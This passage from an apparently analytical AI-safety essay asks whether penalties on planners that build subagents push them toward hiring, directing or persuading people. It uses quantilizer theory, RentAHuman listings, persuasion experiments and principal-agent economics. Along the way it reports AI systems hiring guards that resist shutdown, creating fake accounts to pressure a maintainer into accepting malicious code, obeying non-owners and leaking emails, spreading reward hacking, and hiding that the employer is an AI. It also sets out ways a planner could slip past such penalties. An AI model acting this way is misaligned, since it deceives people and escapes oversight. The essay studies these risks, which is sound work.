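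Someone would first need a source of ordinary human plans to draw from. Jermyn suggests training a language model on human writing and asking it how a good person would do the task. The planner could then draw 100 answers and use the best one. This keeps the hundredfold cap on how much likelier a harmful plan can become, because the planner can choose only a plan that turns up among the 100 draws. However, the model might imitate somebody who only thinks of themselves as good. With more draws, it might also produce the plan of a deceptive AI system posing as a capable human. A writer in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization, calls the question of how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

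There is some experimental evidence, but none of it concerns hiring. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three simulated games, each with a flawed score. In pinball, for example, a player could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three games, the quantilizers did better on the true objective than systems trained to maximize the flawed score. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping robot game, and only with q = 0.01. In the other two, they did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory gave quantilizers a guarantee only in pinball.

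### Ruthless contractors

The planner draws from the top of its ranking, which may contain an unusually large share of bad recruits. Suppose one contractor in 200 dumps used solvent in the river, which makes them cheaper and faster than everybody else. These polluters are 0.5 per cent of all contractors but half of the top 1 per cent, so a planner that picks from that top 1 per cent hires a polluter half the time. The guarantee still holds, because it only caps the chance of hiring a polluter at 0.005 / 0.01, or 0.5.

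Contractors can also respond to how the planner chooses. Readers of Carey's post *When to use quantilization* (2019) discussed a school that picks a new teacher at random from those whose pupils score above some threshold. Carey replied that this works best if the amount of counterfeit performance among the teachers is fixed and finite, and that nothing guarantees this when the teachers are agents, since all of them might exploit the test as far as they can. *Embedded Agency* calls it adversarial Goodhart when agents deliberately degrade a measure by manipulating it. Paint and spray booths can't manipulate a measure, so the risk is greater for plans that involve hiring than for those that involve only materials. If every contractor learns to pad the count of finished vans, the base distribution no longer describes the ordinary hiring that the designer judged safe.

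### Hidden benefits

If hiring does little harm on average, a designer can treat a hundred times that harm as tolerable only if the average counts harm by itself, without subtracting benefits. Suppose 99 hires in 100 have a hidden benefit worth one van, such as training an apprentice, and the remaining one does hidden damage worth 99 vans. On average, people who hire break even. But if the damaging hires have the highest scores, they make up the entire top 1 per cent, and the planner loses 99 vans' worth every time.

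Carey extends Taylor's guarantee to cover this case. If the hidden part of a plan's value averages at least −k under the base distribution and never exceeds c, the quantilizer's expected hidden value is at least:

−k/q − c × (1 − q)/q

In the example, k is 0, c is 1 and q is 0.01, so the limit is −99. If hidden benefits have no upper limit, only pure imitation keeps a guarantee. Hiring may well be such a case, because a job can change somebody's life for better or worse. MIRI likewise notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to turn out either very well or very badly.

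### The same hire by a different employer

A hire that is harmless when a person makes it can be harmful when the planner makes it. Companies routinely pay guards to protect the buildings that house their computers, but if a planner hires guards for its own computers, they may make the planner harder to switch off. If one human decision in 1,000 is to hire such guards, the quantilizer's cap is one in ten, which allows 50 such hires over 500 decisions.

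The inequality still holds here, but the base figure has to be the harm that would follow if the planner itself carried out plans drawn from the base distribution. Records of human hiring don't show that harm. According to Carey's post, the guarantee holds only if people put everything important into either the score or the behaviour they demonstrate. Some safeguards on a human employer are in neither. For example, a manager gets tired, can go to prison, and can usually be in only one place at a time.

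### Harm spread over several hires

The cap applies to each draw, so it weakens quickly over successive draws. Suppose five particular hires are harmless separately but dangerous together, and at each step one person in 100 would make the hire in question. People would make all five by chance once in ten billion tries. A planner that quantilizes each hire separately with q = 0.01 can make each one with a probability of up to 1, so it could choose the dangerous combination every time. An answer to the forum question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* (2023) makes the general point that a hundred actions, each at the 99th percentile, don't add up to a policy at the 99th percentile.

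The planner could instead draw once from the distribution of whole sequences, which would cap the probability of the dangerous combination at one in 100 million. But it would also have to decide in advance how to respond to whatever happened along the way, and the sequence as a whole could be no more than moderately unusual. According to the same answer, this approach suits stacking blocks better than curing cancer, which requires a planner to do something that people are unlikely to do.

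Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) extends quantilizing to a standard model of repeated decisions, and shows that a computer can find the right policy about as easily as in ordinary optimization. The method assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which is false when harm comes from a combination of decisions. The estimate of 0.5 harmful hires in 500 decisions also omits these cases, because it counts only hires that are harmful on their own.

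## Is a planner that recruits people less dangerous than one that builds agents?

Neither a creation penalty nor a quantilizer stops a planner from hiring people for ordinary work. But people are hard to use as tools, and that difficulty may be a safeguard. If so, a penalty achieves its purpose if it pushes a planner from building agents to hiring people.

### The case for human workers

If the planner in the van example ordered a contractor to take over every booking system in town, the contractor could refuse. Contractors could tell the police, warn the owners of the spray booths, or go on strike until the planner dropped the idea. Even a dishonest contractor might take the money and do nothing, leaving the booking systems alone.

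People also lack some of the qualities that make a runaway program hard to contain. They work slowly, which gives others time to notice what they are doing, and they can't copy themselves. They usually stop when the pay stops, whereas a program may keep running after the job is done. A court can send a contractor to prison, so contractors have a personal reason to turn down a criminal job even if they don't care who gets hurt.

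A harmful plan is harder to keep secret when it involves many people. Suppose each person independently has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it. With 20 people, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. With 100, it is over 99 per cent. A hundred copies of one program offer much less protection, because they would probably all make the same choice.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental support for part of this case. People delegated tasks in which cheating paid, and machines were far more likely than human workers to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the machines' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A planner that has to use people instead of software may therefore get less obedience.

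All this supports the claim that hiring is less dangerous than building. Leaving hiring unpenalized requires the stronger claim that hiring adds too little danger to justify a penalty. Suppose the optimizer in the van example would do a million vans' worth of damage and the contractors would do a thousand. The penalty then prevents 99.9 per cent of the damage, but the planner still causes a thousand vans' worth to get 46 more vans painted than it could alone. So even if people are much safer than programs, it matters how well the safeguards hold in practice.

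### A market where software can hire people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI systems hire people for physical and online tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings publicly visible on 20 February. Each listing has an identifier that shows how the poster reached the site. Of the 303, 204 came through the ordinary web page and 99, about a third, came through programmatic channels, which are designed for software. The median offer was $25 per worker.

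A programmatic listing may not come from an AI system acting on its own, because a person can use the same channels directly or approve what an AI system does there. Mehta and Deshkumar found signs of automation. The busiest programmatic account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some listings gave a return address that would make sense only to software running on the poster's own machine. However, a human fraudster with a simple script could leave the same traces. On the other hand, the share of automated listings could be higher than a third, because software can operate a web browser and pass for an ordinary visitor.

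Two coders independently looked for listings with security risks and sorted them into six kinds of abuse. People applied even for some plainly dubious jobs. A listing that paid $15 for each new set of email and phone accounts received 87 applications. Another, which offered $60 for help with one-time passcodes that protect accounts against intruders, received 79. One poster offered $60 an hour to someone who would attend job interviews and daily meetings under another person's professional profile.

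The study gives evidence that people were willing to apply for the jobs, but little evidence that they would have completed them. Posters filled only about 1 per cent of the available places through the web page, and less through the programmatic channels. The market was two weeks old, and over half of the listings dated from its launch week.

### One acceptance or one report

A planner needs only one applicant to accept a harmful job, and the public needs only one to report it, so both become more likely as the number of applicants grows. The median listing on RentAHuman had 29 applications. If nine applicants in ten would refuse a harmful job once they understood it, the chance that at least one of 29 would accept is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95 per cent. If one in 20 would report the job, the chance of at least one report is about 77 per cent. These refusal and reporting rates are invented,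 and real applicants don't decide independently, but the calculation suggests that in an open market refusal is a weak safeguard and reporting a better one.

Employers can also look for workers with fewer scruples. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people chose somebody to decide how much money to give away. They tended to choose whoever would give the least, and donations fell without anyone having to order the delegate to be mean. A planner with a record of which contractors ask questions could similarly hire the ones who don't.

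Reporting works only if workers can tell there is something to report. On RentAHuman, 300 of the 303 listings were labeled as posted by a human, including all 99 from programmatic channels. Workers could therefore learn almost nothing from the label about who was employing them. Workers also see the task but not its purpose. One account posted seven jobs that involved phoning an organization, such as a public library, and sending the answers to a web address. The jobs may have been innocent, but a caller would have had no way to know.

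Suppose only one applicant in 100 recognizes that a job is harmful, and only one in 20 of the people who recognize this report it. The chance that at least one of 29 applicants reports the job then falls from the earlier 77 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. A planner could lower it further by splitting a criminal plan into innocent tasks. The threat of prison also weakens, since it can't deter people who don't know they are helping with a crime.

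### Shirking, speed and distance

Workers who would never report an employer may still cheat one, which also limits what a planner can do. The same paper on delegation cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person. An AI employer might therefore get less for its money than a human one, at least if its workers know it is an AI.

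But employers can demand proof. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 listings from 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept the 779 that offered a task for a worker to complete. Employers asked for photographs in 37 per cent of these and proof of identity in 31 per cent. Such demands make it harder for workers to take the money and do nothing. They may also discourage reporting, because the worker is no longer anonymous to the employer.

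The employer can cheat too. Either Mehta or Deshkumar applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page, sent a screenshot as proof and never heard back. Of the 37 listings that posters had marked as completed, 35 showed no places filled. A planner that cheated workers this way would avoid both the creation penalty and the wages.

Individual workers are slow, but this matters less when a planner can hire many at once. The 303 listings offered 12,049 places in total, and a single listing could offer 500. Jobs like painting a van still take time, but 500 people can each create an account in the time that one person takes. The tasks also covered 46 countries, and workers could do 92 per cent of them remotely, so the planner, the worker and the victim might all be in different jurisdictions, which would make the law harder to enforce.

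The market's operators could provide a safeguard where individual workers don't. Mehta and Deshkumar's seven simple rules for spotting suspicious listings flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. The rules would probably work less well on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after sorting the same 303 by hand. A poster could also avoid several of the rules by rewording a request.

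### Do AI systems hire differently from people?

YeckehZaare's later snapshot of 779 listings allows a tentative comparison between the 72 with a label that linked the poster to an AI agent or bot and the 676 with a human label. Physical action, such as visiting a place, was involved in 75.0 per cent of the agent-linked listings and 44.7 per cent of the human ones. We would expect this difference if software hires people mainly for things that software can't do.

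YeckehZaare doesn't treat the difference as confirmed. The 72 listings came from only 20 display names, so a few busy accounts could have produced much of the difference, and 42 per cent of the listings were for fieldwork. The comparison also wasn't planned in advance. The labels don't show that an AI system acted independently, because users or the site supplied them and nobody checked who designed the task.

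Who did the hiring is much clearer in a case from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real jobs. The company gave its office AI, Bengt, a computer with full internet access and asked it to assemble a gym. Bengt had no body, so it found a worker online. It phoned him with instructions, watched his progress through a camera, paid him ten times the minimum wage and left him a good review. It didn't tell him that it was an AI or that it was watching.

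The worker told the company afterwards that he had guessed the caller was a bot from how it sounded. He thought it was funny and had no complaints. His reaction suggests that people won't refuse work just because the employer is a machine, though he had no reason to refuse a harmless job with excellent pay. The case shows an AI system recruiting a person from start to finish to do something it couldn't do itself, but not what he would have done if Bengt had asked for something harmful.

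### Can a planner talk people round?

A worker's values protect other people only if the planner can't argue the worker out of them. Two large experiments from 2026 give very different impressions of how easily AI systems change people's minds.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders across nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy, discussed it and rated it again. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued for, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

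The last part of the study is closest to recruiting, because the persuaders had to get people to act. After the conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by about 7 pence.

The AI system's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and writing speed, it made only about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Limiting how fast a planner can write to people might therefore protect them better than their own ability to spot falsehoods.

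Most of the effect also wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' influence on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and after about four and a half months the researchers could no longer detect any effect on giving. This fading matters much more if the planner wants a lasting ally, such as the neighbour who comes to care about pink cars, than if it needs somebody for only a few days.

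The second experiment found far less persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 registered voters in three US states a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants had a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally. This shifted support for a specific proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, which was not distinguishable from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted other participants by 21 points.

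One reason is that the hidden version seldom had a chance to argue. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40 per cent of the people in this group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. But this explains only part of the difference. On the study's main scale, hidden persuasion moved the group by 0.034 standard deviations. If all of that came from the 60 per cent who encountered the subject, they moved by about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057, which is still less than a sixth of the 0.36 from the open conversation. A passing remark apparently persuades people much less than a sustained argument does.

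The two experiments are fairly consistent once you account for the setting, and recruiting usually resembles the open conversation. A planner that wants vans painted can advertise the job, and everybody who replies has chosen to discuss it. It also doesn't need to change the average person's mind. If it writes to 5,000 people and needs 20 workers, it can succeed even when 99.6 per cent of them say no. A planner that has to hide what it wants is in a weaker position, more like the hidden chatbot's.

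Neither experiment tested whether an AI system can persuade people to do something they think is wrong. Giving a few pence to a children's charity is very different from keeping safety inspectors out of a garage. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reported a real attempt at harmful persuasion, in which a model under test created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The attempt failed.

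### Recruits that aren't human

The argument that human recruits are less dangerous doesn't cover AI systems that are already running, which a planner can also use without incurring the penalty. These systems may be easier to direct than people. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave AI agents instructions on behalf of people who didn't own the agents. The agents carried out most of the requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as one to transfer their configuration files. A planner that found such agents online might be able to direct them without hiring them.

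AI agents can also spread bad behaviour without giving each other orders. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that only forbidden code could pass it. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. The share was 94 per cent among those who could see that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, and 4 per cent among those who saw only honest work. Vaid then planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. In these networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

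This is influence rather than hiring, because the cheaters didn't pay or instruct anybody and had no larger plan for the others to serve. But the result weakens the hope that existing AI systems would act as independent checks on a planner. People may report a bad plan because each judges it separately. Most of Vaid's agents took a teammate's success as permission, and some said so in their reasoning. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of the agents who saw it went on to cheat.

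Honest agents had some effect. In one experiment, a warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 cases to 18. The warning helped less when the record showed an accepted cheat, and 82 per cent still cheated. One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat. A planner could get around such a model by recruiting a different one, much as an employer can pass over a contractor who asks questions.

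### What would a penalized planner do?

None of these AI systems was under a creation penalty, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a penalized planner would hire. Whoever posted the jobs on RentAHuman could use new software wherever it was cheaper. A penalized planner would also hire people for jobs it would otherwise have given to a program. Some of those jobs would be dull, like copying bookings from one calendar to another. Others might be the ones that would have made the program dangerous, such as getting hold of other people's spray booths. The penalty could therefore make the average hire either more or less harmful.

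The closest experiments each leave out something essential. Köbis and colleagues compared human workers with machines, but the employers were people and faced no penalty for choosing a machine. Holtman's simulated car builder had a penalty term that affected which subagent it built, but it had nobody to hire instead.

A direct test would give one planner a wage budget, access to a job board and the ability to launch new programs, then raise λ from zero. If the case for human workers is right, harm should fall as the planner switches from building agents to hiring people, and people should refuse or report its most harmful jobs. If the planner can find people willing to do whatever it would have programmed agents to do, harm will stay roughly the same while the wage bill rises. The workers would have to be real people, because simulated ones would have only the scruples their designers gave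 them. The most informative version of the experiment would therefore be hard to run ethically, since it would involve offering people harmful work to see whether they accept.

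## Should directing existing agents count?

A creation penalty would stop pushing planners towards hiring if the designer also penalised them for each person they direct. But it is hard to decide who those people are. Somebody who helps a planner may be an employee, who accepts orders within limits in return for a wage; a contractor, who is paid for a result; or an ally, who helps because they want the same thing. A planner could get a van painted through any of these relations, so penalising only one would push it towards the others.

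### Why employees agree to take orders

In *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, the economist Herbert Simon (1951) compared employment with an ordinary sale. As Bartling, Fehr and Schmidt describe his model, a worker under a sales contract promises to carry out a specific task, while an employment contract lets the employer choose the task later, within agreed limits.

Suppose that on Monday a planner knows it is equally likely to need a van sanded or masked on Wednesday. The job it needs will be worth $200 and the other will be worth nothing. Either would cost the worker $80 in time and trouble. If the planner buys a day of sanding in advance, the expected gain for the two parties together is 0.5 × 200 − 80 = $20. If it employs the worker and chooses the job on Wednesday, the gain is 200 − 80 = $120, so the worker can earn more by agreeing to take orders.

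The same reasoning explains why the worker sets limits. Suppose the planner could also order the worker to pour used solvent down the drain, which would save the planner $30 but expose the worker to $500 worth of fines and trouble. Once the wage is settled, the planner would give the order because doing so costs it nothing. A worker who foresaw this would ask for another $500 in wages, so both sides do better with a contract that rules the order out. Bartling and colleagues call the employer's temptation to give such orders "employer moral hazard" and say that Simon weighed it against the value of flexibility.

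A planner may need the flexibility of having employees less than a human employer does, because it can wait until it knows what job it needs done and then hire somebody for it. If it can find people quickly enough, a penalty that covers only employees would be easy to avoid.

Economists also disagree about whether an employer's authority over workers differs from a customer's power over a seller. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz argued in 1972 that it doesn't, writing that an employer can fire or sue a worker "just as I can fire my grocer by stopping purchases from him" (quoted in *Firms Exist to Solve Problems*, a 2023 Essential Scholars chapter on the UCLA school of economics). Klein's *Coase and Simon Got It Right, Alchian and Demsetz Got It Wrong* (2006) defends the view that authority inside firms is real. If Alchian and Demsetz are right, a designer who penalizes giving orders to employees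 must either penalize buying groceries too or draw an arbitrary line between them.

An employer may also have less control than its formal authority suggests. Baudry and Tinel point out that employees develop skills and resources that shift power towards them. If only one painter knows how to run an old spray booth, for example, the planner may have to request that painter's help rather than order it.

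### What lawyers mean by control

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American common law by the American Law Institute, gives lawyers' established definition of acting for somebody else. The relationship arises when a principal shows that they consent to another person acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and that person agrees. Lawyers call that person an agent, but this sense of the word is much narrower than the one used so far, so "worker" is clearer.

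The definition has two main elements, assent on both sides and a right of control. A volunteer who agrees to take instructions qualifies, because payment isn't required. Desai and Riedl (2026) write in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that the right of control means the principal can assess the work, give instructions and end the relationship at any point. A principal can have that right without ever giving an order.

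Control also separates employees from independent contractors. Roughly, an employer has the right to decide how an employee works, while a contractor's customer can only specify the result. *A Legal Basis for Workers as Agents* describes employment as an arrangement in which a manager "tells" workers what to do in exchange for a wage. A painter who must start at eight and use a particular spray gun looks like an employee, while one who promises to paint ten vans pink by Friday and chooses the methods looks like a contractor. An ally who never agreed to take instructions is neither an employee nor a contractor, no matter how hard they work.

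However, a principal can direct somebody without saying how to do the job. In an example from Desai and Riedl, an employer tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over cheaper services at $100 and $75. The employer never mentioned couriers, but the assistant probably had the authority to choose one, because a reasonable person could believe that the employer would agree. A planner could likewise give its workers only a goal and a deadline. A penalty on detailed instructions alone would not cover this kind of direction.

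Recent legal work mostly treats the AI system as an agent rather than a principal. Desai and Riedl ask how a user can keep an AI assistant within its authority. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, asks the same about an AI system told to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Kolt also treats delegation as a separate problem, asking whether such a system may pass work to other agents, human or AI, which would make it a principal too. Kolt doubts that pay, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI systems, which act very fast and make decisions that people can't interpret. This worry largely disappears when a planner hires a person, because these tools were designed for people.

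The planner would not be the legal principal either. The *Restatement* refers to persons, and Desai and Riedl warn against treating software as one. They cite a case in which Air Canada suggested that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about a discount, and the tribunal disagreed. The legal principal of a recruited painter would presumably be the company or user behind the planner. Identifying that principal helps to decide who pays for damage, but it doesn't help a designer judge how far the painter is serving the planner's plan.

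### How much effort can a planner buy?

Pay might seem a better guide than legal status. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom developed a simple model of how pay affects effort, which Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, sets out as follows. A worker chooses an effort e. The planner can't see e, only the result:

x = e + ε

Here ε is luck, with mean zero and variance σ². The planner pays a fixed wage plus a share β of the result. Effort e costs the worker the equivalent of ½ce² in pay, so each extra unit of effort costs more than the last. The worker also dislikes risk, with r measuring how strongly, and would give up ½rβ²σ² in pay to avoid the uncertainty.

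1. The worker chooses e. A little more effort earns β and costs ce, so the worker stops where these are equal, at e = β/c.
2. The planner chooses β. It can use the fixed wage to divide the gains however the two agree, so it wants the total to be as large as possible. The total is the result minus the cost of effort and the cost of risk, or e − ½ce² − ½rβ²σ².
3. Putting β/c in place of e and finding the highest point gives the best share:

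β = 1 / (1 + rcσ²)

With c = 1, r = 2 and σ² = 0.5, the best share is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5, and the worker's effort is also 0.5. A worker who owned the whole result would have β = 1 and exert an effort of 1, twice as much. If the planner offered that share, the risk would cost the worker 0.5, as much as the extra effort brings in, and the total gain would fall from 0.25 to zero.

Better measurement lets the planner get closer to full effort from the worker. If the planner watches the work through a camera and reduces σ² to 0.05, the best share rises to 1 / 1.1, or about 0.91, and effort rises with it. The AI system that hired a man to assemble a gym watched him through a camera.

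An unpaid ally who values the result exactly as the planner does gains 1 from each unit of it, weighs this against the cost ce, and also supplies an effort of 1. In their fuller version of the model, Holmström and Milgrom note in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that the ideal outcome needs no incentive pay when the two parties share an objective. So the person who contributes most to the plan may be unpaid and take no orders.

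A subagent built to share the planner's goal resembles this ally. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, observe that most people dislike work, while developers can in principle design AI systems that don't shirk and so don't need monitoring. They also note that developers can't be sure what goal an AI system has learned. A planner that builds subagents may have the same problem. If the subagent does share the planner's goal, it exerts an effort of 1, compared with 0.5 from an agent hired on the best contract.

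### Why neither pay nor orders measures service

Real jobs involve several tasks, which makes pay an even worse guide. Suppose the planner can count finished vans but can't measure how carefully the painter prepares the bodywork. If it pays per van, the painter will neglect the preparation. Holmström and Milgrom show that when an unmeasured task is essential and competes for the worker's time, the best contract can be a fixed wage. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, within that amount, don't mind how they divide their time. A worker with no performance pay will therefore follow the employer's wishes and is the easiest to direct.

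Holmström cites evidence from the electronics industry, where many firms sold through both employees and independent representatives. The employees earned fixed wages and couldn't sell other manufacturers' products, while the representatives were paid entirely by commission and could sell for anyone. Firms were more likely to use employees when sales were hard to measure, or when tasks other than selling mattered. Similarly, Holmström and Milgrom report that fast-food franchise owners paid the chain at most 10 per cent of sales, while managers of almost identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus.

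A planner could also switch between these arrangements to avoid a penalty, paying commissions if the designer penalized giving orders, or paying wages and giving orders if the designer penalized commissions. Either way, the vans would still get painted, perhaps by the same people.

Pay can also lead people to do things that nobody ordered. Holmström describes how the bank Wells Fargo measured its branch managers' sales every day and tightened their targets. Some managers opened accounts in customers' names without the customers' knowledge. The accounts earned the bank an estimated $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties. A planner that set similar targets could cause similar fraud without giving any improper instructions.

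### How far the models apply

The figure of 0.5 depends heavily on the details of the model. Holmström discusses an example by James Mirrlees in which effort and luck work as they do above, but the planner can choose any pay scheme. If there is no limit on how severe a punishment can be, the planner can get as close as it likes to the ideal result. It pays a fixed wage and threatens a terrible punishment if x falls below some very low level, which would hardly ever happen to a hard worker. Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic, and the example led to a search for conditions under which a simple share of the result is best. But a planner with no scruples about threats might get more effort out of people than the formula suggests.

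Models of principals and workers also tend to neglect large gaps in ability. Few cover a principal much less capable than the worker, which is the case people worry about when they hand a task to a superhuman AI system. When a planner recruits people, the principal is the more capable one. Economists have studied this case somewhat more, for example in work on firms that profit from their customers' mistakes. In the linear model, however, the painter understands the pay formula, knows what the work will cost and can turn down a bad deal. A planner that was much better at bargaining or persuasion might talk the painter into a deal that, according to the model, nobody would accept.

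Most of these models assume that both parties know what the worker could do and that a court will enforce the contract. Neither is certain here. A worker may see only a small piece of a plan, and a planner may not pay.

Economists usually ask how much a principal loses because workers shirk or pursue their own interests, so they treat an effort of 1 as the ideal. Someone trying to limit a planner may welcome the shirking. The economists' models can help predict how much help a planner gets, but estimates of the harm to people outside the contract have to come from somewhere else.

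### Changing the planner's goal

Tests based on pay or orders each miss some people, so a designer could test for influence directly. One candidate rule would penalize the planner for an existing agent whenever changing the planner's goal would change what that agent does. If the planner wanted green vans and the painter would then paint them green, the painter counts. The rule applies whether the planner uses wages, bonuses, orders or persuasion.

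The score from earlier would gain another term:

score(plan) = V(plan) − λ × N(plan) − μ × D(plan)

D is the number of existing agents who pass this goal-change test, and μ (mu) is the penalty for each. The rule isn't a published proposal, and it needs some narrowing before a designer could use it. A supervisor who would switch the planner off if it had a dangerous goal also behaves differently when the goal changes, and penalizing the planner for having supervisors would be perverse. So the rule should count only agents who would serve the new goal.

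The designer must also decide when to imagine the change. The planner could have had the other goal from the start, or it could acquire it after the helper has begun work. The answers differ for several kinds of helper:

| Helper | Different goal from the start | Goal changes once work has begun |
|---|---|---|
| Plumber repairing the spray booth's water supply | Counts if the new goal calls for a different job | Counts only if the planner gives the plumber a new job |
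| Large obedient workforce | Counts | Counts |
| Contractor with a signed order for pink vans | Counts | Doesn't count unless the planner changes the deal |
| Persuaded ally who no longer listens | Counts if the planner would have won them over to the new goal | Doesn't count |

Whether the plumber counts depends on which alternative goals the designer considers. If the planner wanted green vans instead of pink ones, it would need the same water supply, so the plumber would do exactly the same work. If it wanted to open a flower shop instead, the work might change, because the planner might ask for a sink. A designer who considers only similar goals will therefore count the painters but not the plumber, while one who considers every possible goal will count almost anyone the planner hires.

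The obedient workforce is the easiest case. Five hundred people who do whatever the planner asks would serve a new goal as readily as the old one, so the planner's penalty is 500μ whichever moment the designer chooses. This seems right because such a workforce is useful for many plans besides the current one, and measures of power would count it for the same reason.

Contractors are harder to classify. Under the causal test, a painter who has seen the offer has no further reason to care about the planner's policy. But a planner with a different goal would have made a different offer, so the painter's behaviour still depends on the goal. That dependence weakens once the painter signs. If the contract is for ten pink vans, the painter will finish them even if the planner now wants green, unless the planner pays for a change. A designer who tests for dependence by imagining late changes to the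 goal would therefore give the planner a reason to tie its contractors to fixed orders in advance.

The ally is more worrying. Suppose the planner persuades a neighbour that pink vans are a noble cause, and the neighbour stops answering its calls and carries on alone. A late change in the planner's goal wouldn't affect what this neighbour does, so the planner receives no penalty. Yet the neighbour is working at full effort, and not even the planner can call the campaign off. Holtman's suggested penalty does the opposite, exempting subagents that people can stop and penalising those they can't. Under a rule based on late changes, a planner could avoid the penalty by making its helpers impossible to redirect.

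If we imagine that the planner had a different goal from the start, the penalty counts the neighbour, since a planner that wanted green vans would presumably have argued for green. It also counts everyone else whose day would have gone differently in a way that suited the planner. This version is safer for limiting a planner, but it makes the problem of excessive penalties much worse.

### The case for charging

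A directed worker can do what a built subagent would have done. Suppose the planner could either write a program that phones every spray booth in town and books all the free slots, or pay somebody to make the same calls from the same script. Either way, other customers can't get a slot. A creation penalty applies to writing the program but not to hiring the caller, although the planner decides what happens in both cases. The goal-change rule would apply to hiring the caller.

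A planner would also find it hard to escape the rule by relabelling people. Turning employees into contractors changes their legal position, and replacing a salary with a commission changes β, but the planner's goal still determines what they do. The rule doesn't depend on whether Alchian and Demsetz were right about authority, because if employing somebody is like buying groceries, the rule treats the two alike.

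A designer would still need some version of the agent test, because the planner's drill and paintbrush also behave differently when the planner's goal changes. But the designer could apply the test to how people behave in the baseline. A contractor who follows orders so closely that they resemble a tool would then still count as an agent.

### The cost to ordinary cooperation

Treating hiring someone and buying groceries alike is also the rule's main weakness. Nearly every purchase or request a planner makes changes what somebody does in a way that depends on the planner's goal. For example, a shop assistant mixes pink paint because the planner asked for pink.

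This can make it impossible to find a suitable charge. In the example with 60 vans, a planner that works alone finishes 4 and scores 4, while one that hires contractors scores 42 after wages. Suppose that even when working alone it needs three people to do something that depends on its goal: the shop assistant, the owner of the spray booth and the customer, who answers a question about the shade. The hiring plan involves the same three and ten contractors. The scores become:

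- doing nothing: 0
- working alone: 4 − 3μ
- hiring contractors: 42 − 13μ

The planner prefers working alone to doing nothing only if μ is below about 1.33, and prefers working alone to hiring only if μ is above 3.8, so no charge makes it work alone. A low charge leaves it hiring, and a high enough one makes it give up on the vans altogether. A suitable charge does exist once the hiring plan involves at least 29 contractors, so the rule can discourage a large workforce more easily than a small, productive one.

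Penalizing the planner for the customer's answer is particularly unfortunate because designers usually want AI systems to check with people before acting. The planner can avoid a penalty of μ by guessing the shade instead of asking. It can avoid further penalties by not asking whether the customer minds a late delivery, or whether it may use the neighbour's driveway.

One response is to penalize only substantial delegation. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) offers a possible boundary by defining delegation as handing over authority, responsibility and accountability along with a task. The definition normally excludes jobs simple enough for a routine part of a computer program. Asking an agent to run a team of painters would count, but asking it to mix a tin of paint wouldn't. However, a planner could avoid the penalty by dividing the team's work into hundreds of errands, each as simple as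 mixing paint, and keeping all the responsibility for itself.

Penalizing each hour of other people's work removes any gain from dividing that work, because the total hours stay the same. Suppose the three people spend 15 minutes between them on the planner's requests and the ten contractors spend 40 hours each. With a penalty of one van per hour, working alone scores 3.75 and hiring scores about −358. Any penalty between roughly 0.1 and 16 vans per hour ranks the plans correctly, and asking the customer a question adds very little to the penalty.

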